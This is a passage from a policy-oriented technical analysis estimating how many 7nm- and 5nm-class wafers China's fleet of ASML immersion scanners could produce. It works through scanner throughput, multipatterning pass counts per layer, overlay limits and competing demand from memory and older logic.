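The middle case's 74 percent rate efficiency is the product of four of the factors above: 93 percent for mask changes and lot overhead, 87 percent for a chip that needs about 125 fields per wafer, 95 percent for test wafers and rework, and 96 percent for higher doses and extra measurement. The 96 percent is a guess. If a fab's chips fit the standard 96 fields, rate efficiency would be about 85 percent and a scanner would make roughly 138,000 passes a month.

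The high case assumes the fastest version of the machine and almost perfect operation. Its 200,000 passes match the American Enterprise Institute's ceiling by coincidence, since the institute assumed a slower machine with no losses. The low case assumes a fab with many small lots, frequent rework and long waits for particular scanners, which could easily happen on a new multipatterning line.

### Checking the middle case against real output

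ASML sometimes announces how many wafers its scanners process in a day, which can be compared with their rated speed. Boom reported that ASML's more accurate immersion scanners, the line that includes the 2050i and 2100i, reach a stable 5,000 wafers a day within about three weeks of installation. The NXT:870, a dry scanner, averaged over 5,200 a day across 13 weeks. ASML gives a record of 4,600 a day for the 2000i and reports in *DUV lithography systems* that its latest machines have exceeded 6,000.

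| Machine | Wafers per day | Rated speed × 24 | Share of rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i, record | 4,600 | 6,600 | 70% |
| New high-end immersion scanners, stable | 5,000 | 7,080 (at 295 per hour) | 71% |
| NXT:870 dry scanner, 13-week average | 5,200 | 7,920 | 66% |
| Latest NXT machines, best | 6,000 | 7,920 (at 330 per hour) | 76% |

The dry scanner's row is the most informative because it covers 13 weeks, long enough to include bad days. The scanner was available well above 95 percent of the time, yet it delivered only two-thirds of its rated output. Breakdowns therefore accounted for a small part of the gap, and the rest must have come from waiting and from running below the rated speed.

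Before the 1950i shipped, ASML expected it to process well over 4,000 wafers a day in memory production, or about 83 percent of its rated throughput of just over 200 wafers per hour. None of the later figures in the table reaches that share.

A 1980i rated at 275 wafers per hour would make 132,000 to 143,000 passes a month if it ran at 66 to 71 percent of its rated throughput, the share in ASML's sustained figures. The middle case is 9 to 16 percent lower for two reasons. ASML chose those figures to impress customers and investors, so they probably come from well-run fabs. They also count wafers through the machine, with no sign that ASML removed test wafers or rework.

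Older records suggest that the middle case is not too high either. ASML (2010) described a "million wafer club" of scanners that had each processed more than a million wafers in 365 days, or 83,000 a month. It included more than 25 immersion scanners, at a time when the models on sale were rated at about 131 to 175 wafers per hour. The fastest scanner of any type reached a million in 37 weeks, or about 117,000 a month. A 1980i is much faster than those machines, so a fab that got only 80,000 passes a month out of one would be running it poorly by the standards of good fabs in 2010.

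The hourly rate is the most uncertain part of the middle case, because CTS counts all versions of the 1980i together. If all 179 machines from 2024 and 2025 were 1980Fis and the other 91 run at 275 wafers per hour, the average rating would be 311 wafers per hour, and the middle case would rise to about 136,000 passes a month. That is an upper limit for the adjustment, because some of the recent machines may be slower versions.

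Estimates of China's capacity depend heavily on the monthly output assumed for each scanner. At the American Enterprise Institute's ceiling, the 90 machines bought in 2024 could make 217 million passes a year, compared with 130 million at 120,000 passes a month each.

### Speed upgrades

A fab can also raise the hourly rate of a scanner it already owns. ASML sold the 2011 package for the 1950i as a field upgrade, which engineers install at the customer's site. It raised the speed from 175 to 200 wafers per hour at 125 fields. Boom's presentation shows a series of such upgrades for later machines, from 190 wafers per hour to 330. Dutch and US export rules determine which of these upgrades ASML may install in China.

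Raising a scanner's rated speed by 20 percent, from 275 to 330 wafers per hour, increases its monthly passes by about 18 percent if the other factors hold. Each wafer takes 10.9 seconds instead of 13.1, but the 26 seconds of overhead per lot stay the same, so a lot of 25 takes 299 seconds instead of 353. The middle case rises from 120,000 passes a month to about 142,000. Upgrading ten scanners would add almost as much capacity as buying two more at the old speed.

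Several things could reduce that gain. If the track can't coat and develop wafers at the higher speed, the scanner will lose the saved time waiting. Layers that already use the laser's full power gain little unless the upgrade includes a stronger light source. A fab that uses the saved time to measure more alignment marks improves overlay but makes no extra passes, which may be the better choice on a 7nm-class line.

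ASML also sells software that shortens the gaps between lots without changing the rated speed. The 2000i's record of 4,600 wafers a day depended on optional packages of this sort. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* advertises 400 to 500 extra wafers a day from lower overhead. The machine's rated speed is also 20 wafers per hour higher than the 2000i's, which comes to 480 wafers over 24 hours, so adding the two figures would probably count the same gain twice.

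Fabs also get more passes out of a scanner as they learn to run it. ASML reports an average productivity increase of 5 percent over 12 months for its latest machines, which would take a scanner in the middle case from 120,000 passes a month to 126,000 after a year. Many of China's scanners arrived in 2024 and 2025, so some of that improvement may still be to come.

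## How many passes does a 7nm-class or 5nm-class wafer need?

Without EUV, a 7nm-class wafer needs about 40 immersion passes, and a wafer as dense as TSMC's 5nm process would need about 50. A scanner making 120,000 passes a month could therefore do all the immersion work on about 3,000 wafers a month at 7nm-class density, or 2,400 at TSMC's 5nm density. SMIC's newest process, N+3, is often called 5nm but needs only about 42 passes because it is a denser 7nm-class process.

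These counts are estimates because SMIC does not publish how it patterns its layers. The chip-analysis firm TechInsights has reconstructed N+3's complete set of masks, one for each pass, and sells the result to subscribers, according to its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. Analysts making public counts have to infer how SMIC printed the layers from the pitches in opened-up chips.

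### Three ways to split a layer

The finest layers of an advanced chip have a pitch about half the 76 nm minimum that an immersion scanner can print in one pass. The oldest way around this limit is to print and etch twice, a method called LELE (litho-etch-litho-etch). The fab covers the wafer with a hard film, prints every other line and etches those lines into the film. It then strips the resist, applies a fresh coat, prints the missing lines in the gaps and etches again. A final etch transfers the complete pattern from the film to the material underneath. Printing in two passes halves the minimum pitch, and adding a third pass reduces it to a third of the single-pass limit.

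LELE can print almost any shape, including lines that stop and start again, as long as the gaps are wide enough. Its weakness is that the distance between neighbouring lines depends on how accurately the scanner aligns the second pass with the first.

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) needs only one pass to make the lines. For a final pitch of 40 nm:

1. The scanner prints "core" lines at a pitch of 80 nm.
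2. The fab deposits a thin film over everything, tops and sides alike.
3. It etches straight down, which clears the film from the flat surfaces and leaves it standing on the sides of each core line.
4. It dissolves the core. Two thin walls, called spacers, remain where each line was, 40 nm apart.
5. It etches the layer below, using the walls as the mask.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) uses the first set of walls as a new core and repeats steps 2 to 5. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found evidence of SAQP in the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on N+3. The chip's fins, the upright ridges of silicon that carry current through each transistor, are about 32 nm apart. Taken alone, the fin spacing in the processor cores could also have come from an unusual core pattern that alternates between two pitches. But the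 fins in the chip's on-board memory are spaced in a different sequence, and a core pattern with a single 128 nm pitch, halved twice, explains both.

SAQP takes no more scanner time than SADP to make its lines, because the second halving of the pitch happens in deposition and etching tools. It does need more process steps and tighter control. If the core lines come out 1 nm too wide, one set of gaps grows by 1 nm and the set between them shrinks by 1 nm, an error that a more accurate scanner stage would not fix.

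Fabs also use a hybrid called SALELE, which prints the lines in two passes but puts a spacer around the first set before printing the second. The spacer fixes the gap between neighboring lines, so a slightly misplaced second pass does not bring two lines too close together.

### Why spacers still need extra passes

Spacers produce long, evenly spaced, unbroken lines. A chip's wiring consists of short segments, so the fab has to break those lines in millions of places. It uses either a cut mask, which opens a small window over each unwanted piece of line so that an etch can remove it, or a block mask, which covers the spot so that the line never forms there. Either mask requires its own pass.

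The number of cut passes a layer needs depends on how close together the breaks are, because two small windows too close together merge into one. In a SemiWiki article on multipatterning, the rule of thumb is that two breaks in the same line lie at least two pitches apart. At a 40 nm pitch that is 80 nm, just far enough for one immersion pass, but at 32.5 nm it is only 65 nm, so the fab must divide the breaks between two masks.

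Breaks in neighbouring lines can be closer still. A fab can handle these by making alternate lines from two materials, so that etching one doesn't remove the other. A cut window can then overlap a neighbouring line without damaging it. Each material needs its own cut passes, two in total at a 40 nm pitch and four at 32.5 nm. With the core pass, the layer takes three passes at 40 nm and five at 32.5 nm.

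Several designs fit that arithmetic. *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by the lithography blogger chentfred, describes an SMIC patent application in which a quadruple-patterned layer needs one core mask and up to four more for the breaks. TSMC's 2019 paper on its 5nm process mentioned five immersion layers for an EUV-free version of the lowest metal layer, and a contributor to the SemiWiki forum reads these as one core pass and four cuts. Photographs of the EUV-free trial showed badly shaped breaks. Small rectangular windows print as ellipses or circles, and a round cut can leave horns of metal at the line ends.

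Fewer passes are possible if chip designers accept limits on where lines may end. SiCarrier, a Chinese maker of chip equipment, has patented a method that needs three masks. Forum contributor chentfred notes in *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique* that the method works only if the breaks in the lines are not too close together, and thinks four passes is more realistic for a commercial process. To reach 5nm, Chinese researchers at a 2023 conference considered using six masks on one layer.

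### A 7nm-class wafer, layer by layer

SMIC's N+2 process is the best example of a Chinese 7nm-class process. Huawei has sold phone processors made on it since late 2023. Ahmad and Wagner give N+3's pitches and how much each shrank from N+2, so we can calculate N+2's pitches. For example, N+3's gates are 57 nm apart, 9.5 percent less than N+2's, so N+2's must be about 63 nm apart.

Chipmakers form the fins first. Gates, the lines that switch the transistors on and off, cross the fins at right angles. Contacts connect the transistors to the wiring, which is stacked in metal layers numbered upward from M0. Vertical plugs called vias join each metal layer to the next.

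| Layer | Pitch on N+2 | Likely method | Immersion passes | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 30s of nm | SAQP + 2 cuts | 3 | 2–4 |
| Gates | 63 nm | SADP + 2 cuts | 3 | 2–4 |
| Contacts to the transistors | 63 nm | LELE + 1 cut | 3 | 2–4 |
| Vias on contacts and gates (2 layers) | varies | LELE | 4 | 3–5 |
| M0 | 40 nm | SADP + 3 cuts | 4 | 3–4 |
| M1 | 42 nm | SADP + 3 cuts | 4 | 3–4 |
| M2 | 42 nm | SALELE + 1 cut | 3 | 2–3 |
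| M3 | 44 nm | SALELE + 1 cut | 3 | 2–3 |
| Vias between M0 and M3 (3 layers) | varies | LELE | 7 | 5–9 |
| M4 to M6 | about 80 nm | single pass | 3 | 3 |
| Vias between M3 and M6 (3 layers) | varies | single pass | 3 | 3–5 |
| M7 to M11 and their vias | 128–148 nm | single pass, dry scanner | 0 | 0–10 |
| **Total** | | | **40** | **30–58** |

The estimates for the four lowest metal layers are the best supported. The SemiWiki contributor counted the line breaks in photographs of N+2 chips and found that M0 and M1 have enough small, crowded breaks to need three cut passes each. M2 and M3 have fewer breaks, and most are wide enough for the two line-printing passes to make without a separate cut pass. The two-material method could reduce M0 to two cut passes, which accounts for the lower end of the range.

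The remaining rows are rougher estimates. For the fins, one cut pass removes whole fins between transistors and another trims the rest to length. The contributor leaves out vias but says they can need about as many masks as the lines they connect, because small holes are harder for a scanner to print than lines. The seven passes for the three lowest via layers are made up of three for the densest layer and two for each of the others. The pitches of M4 and above depend more on the chip's design than on the process, so the table uses those of the Kirin 9030. An AI processor may well have more layers at an 80 nm pitch, each of which would add about two passes, including those for its vias.

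A fab can choose whether to print the upper wiring on immersion scanners. A dry scanner with a numerical aperture of 0.93 can print a 128 nm pitch at a k1 of 0.31, though this is demanding. A fab short of immersion capacity would move those layers to dry machines, as the middle estimate assumes, but one with spare immersion scanners might not. Dry scanners also handle the dozens of passes that define where the silicon is doped, and the thick power wires at the top.

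The low guesses add up to 30 passes and the high guesses to 58. The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so 33 to 50 is a more useful range.

### Checking the total against published figures

In September 2014, Martin van den Brink, then ASML's president and chief technology officer, forecast that a 7nm process would take 34 patterning steps without EUV and nine with it. The figures come from a trade report of his keynote, quoted in an AnandTech forum thread, *Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*. TSMC did not put its 7nm process into production until 2018, and at the time of the forecast ASML was trying to persuade chipmakers that EUV was worth waiting for. Still, 34 immersion steps is close to the table's 40, and it happens to equal the total for the table's multipatterned layers alone.

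Van den Brink also told eeNews Europe, in *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*, that some 7nm layers would take as many as 13 immersion passes. No layer in the table comes near that, probably partly because fabs changed their designs. By 7nm, the lines in each of the lowest metal layers all ran in one direction, which suits spacers, while earlier processes let lines in the first layer turn corners.

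Tom's Hardware's more recent *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* puts an immersion-only 7nm process at roughly 19 spacer-defined masks from the transistors up to the second metal layer, against about 10 for N7+, a TSMC process that uses some EUV. In the table, the fins, gates, M0, M1 and M2 take 17. The comparison presumably leaves out contacts and vias, which fabs usually print without spacers. The rest of the table adds 23 passes, so using 19 instead of 17 would raise the total from 40 to 42. If the 19 masks include contacts, the table's total is a few passes too high.

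The American Enterprise Institute's figure is much larger, at more than 80 lithography steps, because it covers every kind of scanner. Subtracting 40 immersion passes leaves about 40 for dry scanners, which are much cheaper and easier for China to buy. According to the institute, the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four passes, and the table also has twelve layers with more than one pass.

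The institute's wording could also mean 80 steps before any doubling. The twelve layers take 34 passes between them, 22 more than if each took one, which would bring the total to just over 100. TSMC's 2018 description of its coming 5nm process gives this some support. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, reported that the process would have 30 percent fewer masks than 7nm. It turned out to have about 75, which would imply 107 for 7nm. But TSMC's 5nm process would have needed little more than 100 without EUV, and its finer layers should need more passes than those of 7nm, so 80 or 90 is more plausible for 7nm. Either way, the extra steps would be done on dry scanners, and the immersion count would stay at 40.

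The institute also estimates that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many immersion scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Counting passes gives the lower figure. Replacing 19 masks with 10 cuts the total from 40 to 31, and if four of the 10 are EUV exposures, 27 immersion passes remain, which gives a ratio of 40 / 27 ≈ 1.5.

### N+3 and a true 5nm-class process

SMIC's N+3 process is a scaled-up version of its 7nm-class technology and is clearly less dense than the commercial 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, according to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025). Before anyone had opened a Kirin 9030, observers disagreed about whether SMIC had reached 5nm, and this finding settled the question. Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 108 million of N6, the last of TSMC's 7nm family. They sketch a possible successor, N+4,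 that would reach 138 million and match TSMC's 5nm process.

The table below sets N+2's pass count beside estimates for N+3 and for that hypothetical N+4.

| Layer | N+2 passes | N+3 pitch | N+3 passes | N+4 pitch | N+4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 3 | about 32 nm | 3 | unknown | 4 |
| Gates | 3 | 57 nm | 3 | 54 nm | 3 |
| Contacts | 3 | 57 nm | 3 | 54 nm | 4 |
| Vias on contacts and gates | 4 | varies | 4 | varies | 5 |
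| M0 | 4 | 32.5 nm | 5 | about 32 nm | 5 |
| M1 | 4 | 38 nm | 4 | 36 nm | 5 |
| M2 | 3 | 40 nm | 3 | 35 nm | 5 |
| M3 | 3 | 44 nm | 3 | 44 nm (assumed) | 3 |
| Vias between M0 and M3 | 7 | varies | 8 | varies | 10 |
| M4 to M6 and their vias | 6 | 80–82 nm | 6 | 80 nm (assumed) | 6 |
| **Total** | **40** | | **42** | | **50** |

M0 is the only layer whose pitch becomes too fine for SADP on N+3. Its pitch fell from 40 to 32.5 nm, and SADP would need a core with a 65 nm pitch, which is finer than any immersion scanner can print. SMIC therefore appears to use SAQP there, with three or four cuts depending on whether it makes alternate lines from different materials. The SemiWiki contributor also thinks the vias just above M0 may need one more pass. If M0 takes four passes and the vias need no more than before, N+3 takes the same 40 passes as N+2.

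M1 and M2 also shrank, to about the smallest pitch SADP can produce. With SADP, M1's 38 nm pitch needs a core pitch of 76 nm, which is right at the scanner's limit. The contributor believes SMIC used SAQP for M1 as well, while Ahmad and Wagner found it consistent with SADP. M1 needs four passes either way, because both methods print the core once.

It is less clear how much the transistor layers changed. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* reports that TechInsights saw little improvement in fin and gate pitch, while Ahmad and Wagner's figures imply a 9.5 percent cut in gate pitch. Either way, a fab needs the same number of scanner passes to print gates at a 57 nm pitch as at a 63 nm pitch.

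N+3 gets much of its density from layout rather than finer printing. SMIC places the gate's contact directly on top of the transistor instead of off to one side, and uses only two fins of each type per cell, which makes each row of transistors shorter. SMIC's first 7nm-class process took a similar approach. Its gate and wiring pitches were no finer than those of TSMC's 10nm process, but its shorter cells let it match the density of early 7nm processes (Jones 2022, *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*).

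Those savings are mostly used up, and the number of passes for N+4 would depend on M1 and M2. Ahmad and Wagner expect M2 to shrink to about 35 nm and M1 to 36 nm, both of which need SAQP. SAQP does not add a pass, but below about 38 nm the breaks in each line also become too close for one mask, and every break in M2, even a wide one, would need a cut. M2 would therefore go from three passes to five. The vias would also need more passes, because they have to land on tighter lines. SMIC could save about two passes by relaxing M1 to 54 nm, but that would leave less room for wiring.

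The figure of 50 can be checked against TSMC's own 5nm process, which uses EUV on more than 10 layers, according to *Details of TSMC's IEDM Presentation on N5* (McLellan, 2020), a report from the conference where TSMC presented the process. Each EUV pass replaced more than three immersion masks according to the speaker, more than four according to the conference paper and five according to a diagram. In the table, the ten layers from the contacts to M3, including vias, take 37 passes, an average of 3.7 each.

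If those layers needed four to five passes each, they would take 40 to 50 passes, and the whole wafer would take 53 to 63. This is the more cautious estimate, though SMIC's M0 pitch would be looser than TSMC's 28 nm. McLellan also estimated from a bar chart that TSMC's process has about 75 masks in total and would have had more than 100 without EUV. A reasonable range for a 5nm-class wafer is 42 to 65 immersion passes.

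TSMC said in 2018 that its 5nm process could not be manufactured with immersion scanners. It was describing its own design, pitches and customers' cost expectations. Jones thought 5nm and even 3nm were theoretically possible with immersion alone, but at a high price and with many cut masks.

### The overlay each method needs

The allowed error scales with pitch. ASML's limits for the finished product, 3.5 nm at 7nm and 2.4 nm at 5nm, are both about 9 percent of the tightest wire pitch. The scanner's share at 7nm is 2.5 nm, or about 6 percent of the pitch. The same percentage would give the scanner about 2.0 nm for N+3's M0 and 1.8 nm at a 28 nm pitch.

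A cut can be misplaced by at most a quarter of the pitch before it damages the next line, which is 10 nm at a 40 nm pitch. Other errors use up most of that margin, and ASML's 2.5 nm figure leaves a quarter of it for the scanner. When alternate lines are made of different materials, the cut can overlap the neighbouring line without damaging it, so the margin grows to three-quarters of the pitch, or 24 nm on N+3's M0. If the scanner again gets a quarter of the margin, its limit is about 6 nm.

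With LELE, a fab that tolerates a 10 percent change in the gap between lines can accept an alignment error of 3.2 nm at a 64 nm pitch but only 2.0 nm at 40 nm. The core pass of a spacer layer creates lines that are already aligned with each other, but the whole grid still has to line up with the layer below.

| Pass | Overlay needed | ASML models that meet it between machines | On a single machine |
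|---|---|---|---|
| LELE, 64 nm pitch | 3.2 nm | 1980i, 2050i, 2100i | all five |
| LELE, 40 nm pitch | 2.0 nm | 2050i, 2100i | all five, the 1970i barely |
| Cut, 40 nm pitch | 2.5 nm | 1980i (just), 2050i, 2100i | all five |
| Cut, 32.5 nm pitch | 2.0 nm | 2050i, 2100i | all five, the 1970i barely |
| Cut, 28 nm pitch | 1.8 nm | 2050i, 2100i | 1980i and newer |
| Cut with two line materials, 32.5 nm pitch | 6 nm | all five | all five |

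The 2000i is missing from the middle column in most rows because no figure is available for its overlay between machines. It probably falls between the 1980i and the 2050i. *Lithography continues to drive Moore's law*, an SPIE paper by ASML engineers, presents the 1970i as a machine for scaling down to the 10nm generation, which fits its place in the table.

A fab can therefore print all of N+2 on 1980i scanners. For N+3's M0, it can use newer scanners, keep each wafer on one 1980i, or adopt the two-material method, which requires more deposition and etching. The SemiWiki contributor similarly concludes that M0 is the main N+3 wiring layer that might need a better scanner than N+2 did. TSMC and Intel developed comparable processes on the 1970i and 1980i. The contributor says SMIC has at least five 2000i and four 2050i machines, considers these enough for those layers, and attributes N+3's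 poor yield more to spacer control than to the scanners.

Cuts at 35 and 36 nm on N+4 would need overlay of 2.2 to 2.3 nm, slightly tighter than the 1980i achieves when layers are exposed on different machines. M1 and M2, like M0, would then need a dedicated scanner, a newer scanner or the two-material method. Layers with this requirement would account for 15 of the 50 passes on N+4, compared with five of 42 on N+3.

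### Other chips that use the same scanners

Chinese fabs also use immersion scanners for older logic chips and for memory. Chipmakers rarely publish pass counts for these, so the figures below come from counting the layers too fine for a dry scanner, which cannot print pitches below about 125 nm.

| Wafer | Immersion passes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 28nm logic | 12 | 8–16 |
| DRAM, recent generations without EUV | 20 | 15–30 |
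| 3D NAND flash | 6 | 4–10 |
| 7nm-class logic (N+2) | 40 | 33–50 |
| 5nm-class logic (N+4) | 50 | 42–65 |

According to Tom's Hardware, an immersion scanner can print 28nm-class features in a single exposure, so each fine layer needs one pass. The transistor areas and contacts need one pass each, the gates need two (one for the lines and one to cut them), and about four fine wiring layers and their vias need another eight in total.

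DRAM stores each bit in a capacitor, and its cells repeat across the chip in a regular grid. Spacers suit this grid because a regular pattern needs few cuts. Manufacturers print the capacitor array with two sets of quadruple-patterned lines that cross at right angles, which takes two core passes and perhaps one more to trim the edges. The transistors, the two sets of lines that select each cell, and the contacts take roughly another 12 passes, and the wiring around the edge of the array takes about five. Fabs with EUV can print some of these layers in one exposure, but CXMT has no EUV machines, so it needs multipatterning for every DRAM layer with features below the single-pass limit.

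3D NAND stores data in cells stacked vertically, so manufacturers add capacity mainly by adding layers of film. SemiAnalysis estimates that lithography accounts for 10 to 12 percent of equipment spending for NAND, the lowest share among the main chip types. The finest layer, the lines that read out the cells, takes about three passes: one for the core, one for the trim and one for the connecting pads. Manufacturers usually build the stack in two or three sections, and the deep holes through it take one pass per section. The contacts for those holes take about one more.

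By these counts, one 7nm-class logic wafer uses as many immersion passes as two DRAM wafers, three or four 28nm wafers, or six or seven NAND wafers. A scanner moved from memory to logic might not complete passes at the same rate, since logic fabs run more varied layers and change masks more often. It would also need to be accurate enough for the more demanding passes. A matched-machine overlay of up to 3 or 4 nm may be enough for 12 of the 40 passes on an N+2 wafer, which are either single-pass layers or cuts and lines on the 63 nm gates and contacts.

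## How many advanced wafers could the whole fleet produce?

If every immersion scanner in China printed only 7nm-class logic, the fleet could process about a million wafers a month. Excluding the capacity used by memory makers, older logic lines and foreign-owned plants lowers the maximum to roughly 640,000. SMIC's 7nm-class lines could start about 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, which requires only about 15 scanners. The number of scanners therefore doesn't limit China's advanced output today, though it would if China carried out its plans for 2030.

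### The ceiling if the fleet made nothing else

The calculation has four inputs:

wafers per month = scanners × passes per scanner × share given to advanced logic ÷ passes per wafer

With all 343 scanners working on advanced logic in the middle case:

343 × 120,000 ≈ 41.2 million passes a month; 41.2 million / 40 ≈ 1.03 million wafers.

| Process | Passes per wafer | Whole-fleet ceiling, wafers a month |
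|---|---|---|
| N+2 (7nm-class) | 40 (33–50) | 1,030,000 (820,000–1,250,000) |
| N+3 (denser 7nm-class) | 42 | 980,000 |
| N+4 (hypothetical 5nm-class) | 50 (42–65) | 820,000 (630,000–980,000) |

This estimate includes the full capacity of the 45 older scanners. They can't print the most sensitive layers, but 12 of the 40 passes on an N+2 wafer tolerate loose overlay. A million wafers need about 12 million such passes, more than twice what the older scanners could perform.

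Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, a SemiAnalysis article, did a similar calculation for SMIC's first 7nm-class fab, which they had heard would have 15 immersion scanners. They assumed 60 passes per wafer and 165 wafers per hour, half the 1980Fi's rated speed, in case SMIC used twice the standard dose:

15 × 165 × 730 / 60 ≈ 30,000 wafers a month.

This estimate leaves out downtime and waiting. But 165 wafers an hour nonstop comes to 120,000 passes a month per scanner, the same as the middle case, so the low assumed speed happens to make up for the missing losses. The figure of 60 passes per wafer was also deliberately cautious, since only about 40 layers were thought to be critical. With 40 passes, the same 15 scanners could process 45,000 wafers a month.

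### What memory, older chips and foreign plants use

CXMT is the largest single user to subtract. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put its capacity at slightly over 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025 and expected 300,000 by the end of that year. Figures from the research organisation Epoch AI imply a total of about 330,000 a month by the end of 2026, with 30,000 of those, about 9 percent, going to high-bandwidth memory (HBM, the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor).

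Capacity for older logic is harder to estimate. SMIC's capacity in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to 1.097 million 200 mm wafers a month, and 300 mm wafers brought in 78 percent of its wafer revenue, according to the industry site AnySilicon. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one, so if 300 mm wafers also made up 78 percent of capacity, SMIC could produce about 380,000 of them a month. The true number is lower because the 300 mm lines include SMIC's most expensive processes, which raise their share of revenue above their share of capacity. Many of those lines make 40nm and older chips, which need few or no immersion passes. The table assumes 250,000 wafers a month of 28nm-class logic across all Chinese-owned fabs, which is a guess.

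| Use | Wafers a month | Passes per wafer | Scanners needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT, DRAM | 330,000 | 20 | 55 |
| YMTC, flash memory (assumed) | 200,000 | 6 | 10 |
| 28nm-class logic (assumed) | 250,000 | 12 | 25 |
| Foreign-owned plants (assumed) | – | – | 40 |
| SMIC, 7nm-class logic | 45,000 | 40 | 15 |
| **Total in use** | | | **145** |
| **Remainder of the 343** | | | **198** |

The first four rows account for 130 scanners, leaving 213 that could in principle print advanced logic, including the 15 that already do. At 120,000 passes a month each, those 213 could process about 640,000 wafers a month on 7nm-class processes, 610,000 on N+3 or 510,000 on N+4.

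Chinese fabs almost certainly don't have 198 idle scanners. About 60 to 119 may be in storage, judging by how far purchases ran ahead of need, which leaves 79 to 138 unexplained. Some of those must be in lines that fabs are still equipping, including the ones Huawei is building for itself. The guess for older logic could also be too low, but doubling it would account for only 25 more scanners.

Lower productivity would explain more. If each scanner made only 80,000 passes a month and every type of wafer needed the most passes in its estimated range, the same output would require 267 scanners. The other 76 would be well within the estimated number in storage. Real fabs probably fall between this case and the middle one, which would make 640,000 optimistic.

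Even on these pessimistic assumptions, the fleet could produce at most about 166,000 advanced logic wafers a month, nearly four times SMIC's present capacity. But fabs would have to install the stored scanners to reach that output, because those already installed would have no spare capacity.

### If only the newer scanners can print the tightest layers

The ceiling could be lower for N+3 and N+4, because their finest layers need better overlay between machines than the 1980i offers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains in *Litho World & Commerce* that no one had attempted as many immersion passes as a 7nm process required. The US rules of October 2022 and the Dutch rules of June 2023 limited immersion scanners because it is difficult to keep machines matched over so many passes.

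China has 28 2000i and 2050i scanners. At 120,000 passes a month each, they make 3.36 million passes a month. The SemiWiki contributor counts at least nine of them at SMIC, which make at least 1.08 million of those passes.

| Layers reserved for newer scanners | Passes per wafer | Ceiling with all 28 | Ceiling with SMIC's nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+3, lowest metal layer only | 5 | 670,000 | 216,000 |
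| N+4, lowest three metal layers | 15 | 224,000 | 72,000 |
| N+3, everything up to M3 | 36 | 93,000 | 30,000 |
| N+4, everything up to M3 | 44 | 76,000 | 25,000 |

The restriction hardly matters for N+3, because the 28 newer machines could print the lowest metal layer on 670,000 wafers a month, and the rest of the fleet could handle only 610,000. For N+4, it would cut the ceiling by more than half, to 224,000 wafers a month. SMIC alone could make 72,000.

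The bottom two rows are too strict, because the gates and contacts below M3 tolerate looser overlay. A fab can also print the tightest layers on dedicated 1980i machines or use the two-material method. Patel, Ahmad and Xie thought the 1980i's overlay was good enough to make 5nm-class chips at acceptable yields. If they are right, the newer scanners are useful but not essential.

### Which input matters most

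The next table starts from 640,000 wafers a month and changes one input at a time, always reserving enough scanners for memory, older logic and foreign plants.

| Input | Range tried | Ceiling, 7nm-class wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Passes per scanner per month | 80,000–200,000 | 340,000–1,250,000 |
| Scanners in the country | 300–380 | 510,000–750,000 |
| Passes per 7nm-class wafer | 50–33 | 510,000–770,000 |
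| Passes per DRAM wafer | 30–15 | 560,000–680,000 |
| Scanners still in storage | 119–60 | 280,000–460,000 |
| Scanners given to advanced logic | 15–213 | 45,000–640,000 |

The last row has by far the widest range, a factor of 14. It depends on who owns the scanners and what the owners choose to make, which engineering estimates can't determine.

Among the technical inputs, the number of passes per scanner affects the production ceiling most, because a slower scanner prints fewer logic wafers and also means memory fabs need more machines. Uncertainty in the fleet count, which gets most of the press attention, changes the ceiling by only about a fifth either way.

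Moving a scanner to advanced logic displaces 6,000 DRAM wafers or 10,000 28nm logic wafers for every 3,000 7nm-class wafers gained. SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*), so taking scanners from its older lines would mean turning customers away.

### Could the machines bought in 2024 make several million wafers?

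The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the 90 or so scanners China bought in 2024 "could sustain several million 7 nm–class wafer starts". It doesn't give a period for the wafer starts, but they are presumably annual, like its estimate of passes.

At the institute's theoretical ceiling of 217 million passes a year, the 90 machines could process 5.4 million wafers at 40 passes each. In the middle case they make only 130 million passes:

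130 million / 40 ≈ 3.2 million wafers a year.

That is about 270,000 a month, which is barely enough to support the claim of "several million" a year. The pessimistic assumptions of 80,000 passes a month per machine and 50 passes per wafer don't support it, since they give only 1.7 million. Uncertainty about the number of machines matters less. Even if China bought only 65 in 2024, the fewest consistent with the House Select Committee on the CCP's sales data, those machines could still produce 2.3 million wafers a year in the middle case.

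China's 90 scanners could expose several million wafers a year, but only if they all print 7nm-class logic all year and the other tools needed to process every wafer are available. SMIC's capacity of 45,000 wafers a month, or 540,000 a year, is a sixth of that total. The calculation is not a forecast of how many wafers China will make.

### Estimates of capacity and targets

Published figures for China's advanced capacity are hard to compare because they cover different groups of chips. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* collects several of them, including a Nikkei report from February 2026 that China made fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7nm and 5nm. The aim was to reach 100,000 within one to two years and to add another 500,000 by 2030. (The headline gives the 2030 target as half a million in total, but the article says the 500,000 is additional.)

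TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) describes the target more loosely, as covering "relatively advanced chips", including those at 7nm and potentially 5nm "performance levels". A chip made on N+3 could presumably count as 5nm under this description, even though its transistors are less dense than those of a true 5nm process.

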